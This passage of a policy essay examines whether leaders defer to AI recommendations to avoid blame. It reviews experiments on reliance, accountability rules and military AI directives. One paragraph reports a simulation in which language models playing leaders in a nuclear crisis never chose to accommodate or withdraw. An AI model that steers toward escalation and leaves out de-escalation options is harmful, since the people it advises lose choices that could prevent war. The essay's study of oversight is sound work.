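They seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. Workers could choose whether public feedback on their profile would emphasise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. They were more than twice as likely to choose confidence when the feedback would also reveal how much they had used the AI. The fear was reasonable, because when Almog asked returning workers to rate one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people relied less on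 AI when they were observed, even though the observer could not affect their pay or reputation.

These results fit Weitzner's model, in which overriding an algorithm can make a worker look skilled. They seem to conflict with Angelova and colleagues' finding that, just before an election, American judges more often followed recommendations to detain defendants. But as Almog observes, an election changes a judge's incentives as well as public scrutiny, so the judges' behaviour doesn't show the effect of scrutiny alone.

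The two kinds of observer may also have had different information. Almog's specialists saw a worker's overall accuracy and rate of reliance, but not the particular images on which the worker had rejected correct advice. A leader's critics usually start with one disaster and look for the advice behind it. A prime minister might be embarrassed if a newspaper reported that they followed an AI nine times out of ten, but still be glad to have its recommendation on file after a military strike went wrong. If so, publicity about a leader's general reliance on AI would discourage deference, while publicity about the advice behind a single failure would encourage it, though no experiment has compared the two.

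A better experiment would make the officials' decisions public in every case and vary only whether observers later learned what the AI had recommended. It would also count how often officials asked for a second plan, because they can question advice and still follow it.

### What studies of reliance found

Feier and colleagues suggested that a wish to shift responsibility could explain why people sometimes rely on machines too much and sometimes too little. Most researchers who study reliance have instead looked at trust, knowledge and task difficulty.

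Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran much the same experiment three times in the Netherlands. Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance, supposedly with 95 per cent accuracy. Some read that an algorithm had produced the score, and others read that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to follow.

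| Participants | Date | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Participants in these experiments did not show automation bias, which would have led them to follow the algorithm more often than they followed the consultants. The citizens followed the two about equally often, with differences that could easily be due to chance, and the civil servants followed the algorithm less often. Most participants in every group went by the written evaluation.

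The civil servants took part a few weeks after the Dutch cabinet had resigned over the benefits scandal. A third of them mentioned that case when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. The 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm's score 6.9 per cent of the time and the consultants' score 8.8 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that the scandal had made officials warier of algorithms.

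The officials may have been wary because they had learned that algorithms make mistakes, or because they had learned that governments get blamed for relying on bad ones. Only the second explanation would be blame avoidance, and it would mean that fear of blame can reduce deference after a scandal. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not vary or measure blame. They also placed the contrary evidence beside the score, so nobody had to look for it.

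Time pressure played a larger part in the experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, who surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change their own. They read that this adviser either had been tested extensively or was still being tested. The researchers chose at random whether its recommendation was correct.

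Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time, though some of those changes corrected a mistake. The estimated chance of switching after an AI's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it, and that those who know more have learned its limits. Participants also switched more in the harder rounds, and less if they had done well during practice. These results are evidence that people rely on AI because they believe it or cannot check its advice. They do not show whether protection from blame also matters, because the researchers did not vary or measure blame and a wrong answer had no consequences.

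In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey, from 2022, who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide, and only cases where the AI disagreed with their first answer.

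Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of these cases and the public in 9.0 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, cadets in 44.4 per cent of cases and the public in 45.1 per cent. These percentages are shares of all the cases, whether the AI was right or wrong. Across all rounds, cadets switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but it hardly mattered to them whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

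Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may have made the cadets more discerning, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent of their practice answers right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The three years between the surveys could still matter, because young people had gained far more experience of AI by 2025.

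The experiment could not detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a system raises no alarm. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described such an error at Minab, where staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence. Kahn and colleagues also did not vary or measure blame. Cadets who misidentified an aircraft did not have to answer to a commander or to voters.

The study of people closest to national leaders, *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), measured trust in AI, not reliance on it. It surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers read about a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology, and rated their trust in nine randomly generated versions of it. This design, called a conjoint experiment, varies several features at once to estimate how much each one affects trust.

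On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust averaged 0.68 when humans and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. It fell to 0.47 when the system caused the most civilian casualties. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." The scenario was more about a technology used in war than a system that advises a president, but Lushenko argues that officers' attitudes carry over to strategic decisions.

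Lushenko found that officers who favoured congressional approval for the use of AI trusted it more. He suggests that such approval "may help shield commanders from blame" when mistakes happen, but he did not vary or measure blame. The result is also statistically weak, and the officers may just have trusted politicians to prevent reckless uses. He expects leaders who adopt an AI's recommendations for a failed war to face anything from censure to removal from office. If leaders expect this too, they may think the advice offers them little protection.

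### How cover could reduce questioning

A government's choice of AI system could weaken later questioning of its advice, because staff who want political cover might pick a system they expect to give a welcome answer. There is good evidence that leaders choose people this way, since President Bush appointed a general whose opinion the White House already knew. It is an inference that they would do the same with AI.

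In the second Dutch experiment, participants of Dutch descent followed a low score 12.3 per cent of the time when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name and 8.6 per cent when she had a typical Dutch one. The statistical evidence is borderline, but it suggests that people accept advice more readily when it matches what they already think. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected this tendency to be stronger with an algorithm, which could act as a "moral buffer" by making people feel that the machine was in charge. The algorithm made no reliable difference, and the civil servants in the third experiment were less likely to let the Moroccan-Dutch teacher go. A leader may therefore question unwelcome advice harder than welcome advice, but these results don't show that AI strengthens this tendency.

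Political cover could discourage a leader from asking for alternatives once a recommendation arrives. This is only an inference, drawn mainly from the earlier illustration in which a protected leader gained nothing from an inquiry that could find only a slightly better option. Albright showed that a recommendation can change bail decisions without adding information, but did not show that judges asked fewer questions.

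If an AI system leaves out important options, failing to ask about them could have serious consequences. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure. The models were playing leaders, not advising them, and newer models may behave differently. But if an advisory system had the same tendency, a leader who asked only which of its plans was best might never consider backing down.

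A leader could also ask for alternatives but keep any doubts out of the record. The evidence for this is stronger, although it concerns advice from senior officers, not AI. Obama's officials were alarmed in 2011 when Admiral Mullen put a warning in writing. AI makes it easier to keep only one side of the argument on file. Almog notes that its recommendations leave a durable trace, while it is hard to establish afterwards who said what in a meeting. If a leader took the AI's advice in writing and heard objections only in conversation, a later inquiry would find a confident recommendation and no sign that anyone had disagreed. The claim that leaders would arrange this deliberately is an inference.

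Leaders who question AI advice less to avoid blame might be wrong to do so. The mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had examined the scan independently before seeing the AI's result, and the Robodebt commission blamed Morrison for not asking a question. A leader who knew this might want a record of careful checking, especially if the checks supported the recommendation.

Subordinates have their own reasons to stay quiet. If a staff officer persuades the leader to drop the AI's plan and the alternative fails, colleagues will remember who argued against the AI. An officer who knows that the leader values the plan as political cover has another reason not to object, because a written objection would weaken that cover. Lushenko argues, but did not test, that commanders shape how their subordinates adopt AI and that trust in it can be partly a performance for others. Almog's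 work on freelancers suggests that an officer might instead object to avoid looking dependent on software.

Even mild reluctance could matter when several people review a plan. Suppose four officers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing a flaw and mentioning it. The chance that at least one speaks up is about 76 per cent. If half of those who would have spoken stay silent, each officer's chance falls to 15 per cent, and the chance that the leader hears of the flaw falls to about 48 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how political cover for a leader affects the willingness of staff to object.

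### Why a leader might question the advice anyway

Leaders who expect to be blamed whatever the AI recommended may have good reason to examine its advice, and some evidence suggests they should expect this. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports an experiment in which people held a human more responsible for a team's morally bad outcomes when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. The researchers found this notable because people are usually quick to blame an AI when they can.

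However, that comparison is about who the teammate was. A leader who already has an AI's recommendation still has a reason to defer to it if overriding it would bring more blame.

Heavier blame can encourage a leader to ask questions even when it doesn't change when they would override the AI. If blame for following the AI and blame for overriding it both rose by 50%, their ratio would stay the same, and so would the point at which the leader overrides it. But an inquiry that might reveal a much safer option would now save the leader 50% more blame. The leader would be more willing to spend time and effort on that inquiry, though still uninterested in one that could find only a slight improvement.

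The experiment by Leib and colleagues also suggests that being held responsible is different from being punished, since the two did not match. A leader might therefore accept that the public will hold them responsible and still expect the AI's advice to soften the consequences.

A different objection is that some deference is justified. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that 90 per cent of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. If leaders' judgment were equally poor, pressure to follow a good system would prevent more mistakes than it caused. The cadets and the public often rejected correct advice, which suggests that leaders' judgment could be that poor. Kahn and colleagues give a fatal example from 1988, when the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes rejected correct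 output from its combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to striking events. A head of government may also have private information, but an overconfident leader would claim to belong to that 10 per cent. Researchers can tell good judges from bad ones because courts produce thousands of bail decisions, whereas a leader might decide on war once or twice in a career.

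That shortage of cases also makes it hard to know when to defer to an AI on questions of war. By contrast, officials can test a system that identifies aircraft on thousands of images before anyone relies on it. A leader who knows a system has passed such tests can reasonably skip some checks on each recommendation. But the tests can't show whether today's data are correct. American forces fed Maven an outdated record of the school in Minab, so even a leader with an excellent system would have needed someone to ask when the site was last checked.

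## Which accountability rules would change the incentive?

Accountability rules could weaken the incentive to defer to AI if they held leaders personally accountable for how they reached a decision, by the same standard whether they followed the AI's advice or overrode it. The official rules on military AI mostly concern operators, commanders and defence officials. The evidence for better rules comes from students, pilots, doctors and managers, and none from heads of government.

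### When does having to justify a decision help?

Having to justify a decision improves people's thinking only under certain conditions. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the research, concludes that people think hardest and most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how people decided than about the result. Knowing what an audience wants lets people simply offer it, and they tend to defend positions they have already taken. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

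Elected leaders rarely meet these conditions. They usually know what their party and the press think, and they have often publicly committed to a position. If their critics respect an AI system, its recommendation is also the easiest answer to defend.

Researchers distinguish outcome accountability, which judges people by results, from process accountability, which judges them by how they decided. Suppose a leader rejects an AI's recommended option, which has a 40 per cent chance of failure, for one with a 30 per cent chance, and the chosen option fails. People judging the outcome would conclude that the leader ignored good advice and caused a disaster, while people judging the process would see that the leader chose well and was unlucky. Process accountability could therefore remove the extra blame for overriding the AI.

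Most laboratory evidence favours process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) cites experiments in which process accountability led people to search more thoroughly, estimate probabilities better and abandon failing investments more readily. Outcome accountability may also encourage people to conform. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) discusses the worry that intelligence analysts judged only on accuracy would make the same forecasts as everyone else, because an agency can't dismiss them all. A leader who follows an AI system that allied governments also use might feel similarly safe from blame.

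Patil and colleagues doubt that the laboratory results carry over to real organisations. Participants in most of the experiments didn't know which procedures their evaluators considered good, so they had to think of every likely objection. Officials usually do know, so they can follow the approved procedure even when it is bad. Outcome accountability also did better than process accountability in some experiments, including one on tasks that required people to weigh information as a whole rather than piece by piece. Decisions about war probably require both kinds of thinking.

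### Accountability and automation bias

Accountability can reduce automation bias, though it has worked better on experimental volunteers than on professional pilots. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which students who were not held accountable flew simulated flights with a computer aid that was right about 94 per cent of the time. They knew that their gauges were always right. Six times, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, and only one student followed none.

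Burdick, Skitka and colleagues proposed accountability as a remedy in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested it in an experiment published in 2000. Participants who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions followed fewer wrong instructions from an automated aid and missed fewer problems that it had not reported.

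The result for pilots was weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking. Perhaps the experimenter's instruction added little because the pilots already considered themselves responsible for the aircraft. Telling a president that he or she will be held accountable could add little for the same reason.

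This work is more than 25 years old, and the aids it studied were simple compared with software that can argue for its advice. It also concerns misplaced trust in a machine rather than deference for political cover. A leader who defers for cover already feels accountable, and the wrong kind of added pressure could make that leader defer more.

### Whom do the official rules make responsible?

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, gives responsibilities to operators, commanders and senior defence officials, but not to the president. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the version issued on 25 January 2023 requires weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association says the directive does not define "appropriate levels". DefenseScoop's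 *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) explains that senior officials oversee development, testing and use. According to Breaking Defense, they must work through a full-page flowchart of decisions before a weapon can go ahead.

The Pentagon may soon loosen the directive's requirements. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered it to revise the directive within 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a new version shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. The revision was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up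 For Debate* gives the deadline as early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

The directive is also about weapons, while a leader is more likely to get advice from planning software. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would have the Pentagon extend its AI policy to systems that influence planning, target development and recommendations to attack. The Senate has drafted more specific rules, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls their path through Congress uncertain.

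The Pentagon's targeting doctrine has moved towards more automation. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an unpublished revision from April 2026 that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

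The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy has a wider scope, covering military AI generally, including decision support. The United States launched it in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, agreeing to use AI within a responsible human chain of command, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and to train users to reduce automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding, and it sets no separate duties for presidents or prime ministers, even those who head the chain of command.

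These texts could even help a leader avoid blame, because they name the leader's subordinates. Lukas Filler, in the DKI APCSS chapter on responsibility, warns of "moral car washing", in which senior leaders claim they lacked knowledge or control and accountability falls on their subordinates. He contrasts this with the rule for American naval captains, who answer for a negligent collision even if they were asleep when it happened. A president who relied on a faulty system faces voters and possibly impeachment, but is not subject to a comparable rule.

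### Recording a judgment before seeing the advice

A rule could require leaders to write down a provisional judgment, with reasons, before they see the AI's recommendation. This would mainly reduce the blame for overriding the AI, since a leader could show that the reasons for disagreeing were not invented afterwards. In the blame model, a leader whose decision failed received 6 points of blame for following the AI and 10 for overriding it. If the record cut the 10 points to 7, an alternative that failed 30 per cent of the time would carry 2.1 points of expected blame, compared with 2.4 for an AI recommendation that failed 40 per cent of the time, so the leader would choose the safer alternative.

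The best evidence for this rule is the experiment in which mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. But a radiologist can look at the scan directly, whereas a leader depends on briefings written by staff. If the staff have already seen the AI's plan, the leader's supposedly independent judgment will be partly the AI's. The rule would work better if a separate team prepared the first briefing without the AI.

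People may also find it hard to give up a judgment they have written down, so the rule could lead them to defer too little. INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000) describes a study in which auditors and salespeople distorted new information to favour whichever option was already ahead. Holding them accountable reduced the distortion to a limited extent among the salespeople, but not among the auditors. Kahn and colleagues' cadets, who also answered before seeing any advice, often rejected correct recommendations, though nobody tested whether answering early made them stubborn.

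A cautious leader could get around the rule by writing something vague enough to fit any recommendation. To prevent this, the form could require a preferred option, an estimate of its chance of failure, and the evidence that would change the leader's mind.

### Giving reasons for following as well as overriding

Requiring an explanation only when somebody rejects a system's advice, as many organisations would find natural, would strengthen deference, because every override would carry an extra burden even if it succeeded. Suppose the trouble and exposure of writing the explanation count as half a point against the leader. In the blame model, the leader would then override only for an alternative that failed less than 19 per cent of the time, down from 24 per cent without the explanation. If following the AI required an explanation too, the two burdens would cancel out and the threshold would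 return to 24 per cent.

Equal paperwork therefore removes a new distortion but leaves the original one. To reduce that one too, the rule would have to raise the blame for following the AI carelessly. It could require the leader to say what staff had checked and which alternatives they had considered, with "the system recommended it" not accepted as a reason. If a leader followed the AI, the decision failed, and a poor answer raised the blame from 6 points to 8, the threshold would rise to 32 per cent.

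Under Kentucky's bail law and in an experiment by Aschauer and colleagues, people who followed advice were spared from explaining themselves. People followed the advice more in both cases, though in the experiment only when it came from a human expert. Neither case isolates the effect of the rule.

Written reasons can easily become a formality. Tetlock and Mellers describe critics' fear that process accountability will produce a facade of rigour meant to deflect awkward questions. Staff could copy the same paragraph into every file, or ask the AI that made the recommendation to write the justification for accepting it.

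Leaders may also write what their audience wants to read. *Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 study of advertising professionals in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could make managers emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to over what was most accurate. Accountability also made them more confident, whether or not they were right. A reviewer who sometimes challenged leaders' reasons and had hard-to-predict opinions would come closer to Lerner and Tetlock's conditions.

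### Preserving the advice and the questions

Preserved records would let an inquiry see what the AI recommended, what the leader asked and what anyone warned. Filler calls the ability to reconstruct how a system produced its output traceability, and distinguishes it from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the result. He argues that an audit trail provides evidence against a commander, not an excuse. For a political leader, a record could provide either, since the AI's recommendation supports the decision and an ignored warning undermines it.

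Leaders have a reason not to ask about doubts if the answers will go on file. In the blame model, an inquiry that put doubts on file raised the leader's expected blame from 2.4 points to 3.1. If a government preserves only formal documents, frank discussion will probably move to corridors and telephone calls.

The rule might still work if it made silence as damaging as an ignored warning. Suppose the blame for a failure after following the AI also rose to 8 points if the log showed that the leader had asked nothing. The leader would then expect 3.2 points of blame without an inquiry and 3.1 with one, which is a slight reason to order it. The Robodebt commission treated Morrison's silence this way, but its verdict came eight years after his decision, and a leader who expects such a long delay may not care much about the verdict.

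Records could also protect subordinates. Tetlock and Mellers report an argument that some accountability for results helps dissenters, because someone who suffers for an unpopular forecast can expect compensation if it proves right. A dated note that the leader could not delete would similarly help a staff officer who objected to the AI's plan. Sealing the notes for a fixed period might make officers more candid, but it would delay any public judgment of the leader, and the notes could still leak.

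### An independent review after grave harm

An automatic review after serious civilian harm would make the public more likely to learn how a leader had used the AI's advice. Leaders could then face more blame for following the AI without checking and less for overriding it with good reason. Hudson (2026), in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, proposes that credible evidence of such harm should trigger suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation of the system's role. He notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended reviews after military action, with retesting or suspension when doubts arise about an AI's reliability, safety or legality. Hudson offers no evidence that his rule would change leaders' behaviour.

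A review would need a standard for judging deference. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes between weak and strong forms of the bias. In the weak form, people follow a system without checking readily available evidence against it. In the strong form, they know of that evidence and follow the system anyway. The article treats the weak form as plausibly negligent. A reviewer could therefore ask what evidence was readily available, such as the Minab school's public website, and who should have checked it. For a president, the reviewer would usually ask whether anyone had been told to check.

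Bo wants accountability to cover the whole system of people and machines, which would make a review look beyond the last officer to approve a target. The review would also have to reach a separate finding on each senior decision-maker, so that a leader couldn't avoid blame by sharing it with many others.

The government under review may control the reviewers, the documents and the date of publication. The Pentagon's unpublished Minab report shows how far an internal investigation can fall short of Hudson's proposal. A rule that suspends a valuable system in wartime also gives officials a reason to deny that the harm occurred. Someone outside the defence ministry should therefore decide whether to start a review, although a body with access to secret intelligence can never be wholly separate from the state.

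Since only disasters would trigger a review, leaders might still see it as a judgment on results. Reckless deference that turned out well would go unexamined, and a reviewer who knew that people had died might struggle to recognise a reasonable decision. Reviewing a random sample of decisions that caused no known harm would reduce both problems. Tetlock and Mellers treat a mixture of process and outcome accountability as a serious option, because each can correct some of the other's faults.

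### Can human oversight make a flawed system look acceptable?

All four rules assume that a human can judge an AI's advice if the incentives are right. In 2022, the scholar Ben Green challenged that assumption after examining 41 policies that required humans to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do this job, because they can't reliably tell when to override an algorithm. The policies then make flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the human in charge, who takes the blame for faults in a system the agency chose.

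The same objection applies to the Pentagon's assurance to Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop" for critical decisions. Hudson points out that someone who sees only a final recommendation, and has seconds to decide, can't exercise much independent judgment.

Some people do oversee algorithms well, including a minority of the bail judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* and most of the Dutch civil servants who had contrary evidence. These results support oversight by selected people with good information, which is less than most official policies promise.

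Filler responds that commanders also exercise control earlier, when they set a system's limits and decide which missions it may support, so human control does not depend on the last few seconds. This is persuasive for a head of government, who has more time and power at that stage than during a crisis. The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and proposes keeping human oversight but building distrust of overseers into institutions. Independent review after harm would fit that approach.

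Green would put the main check before a system is used. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that its plan for human oversight works in practice, and the public would have to approve. For military AI, a legislative committee with access to secret test results might have to stand in for the public. The process could record which leader chose the system. Dutch respondents held public bodies more responsible for algorithms those bodies had developed themselves, which suggests that visibly helping to create a system makes it harder to deny responsibility for its failures.

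Approval could become another form of political cover, as the legislature's backing may have been for Kentucky's judges. A president whose system had passed Green's test could tell voters that Congress had examined both the software and the checks on it.
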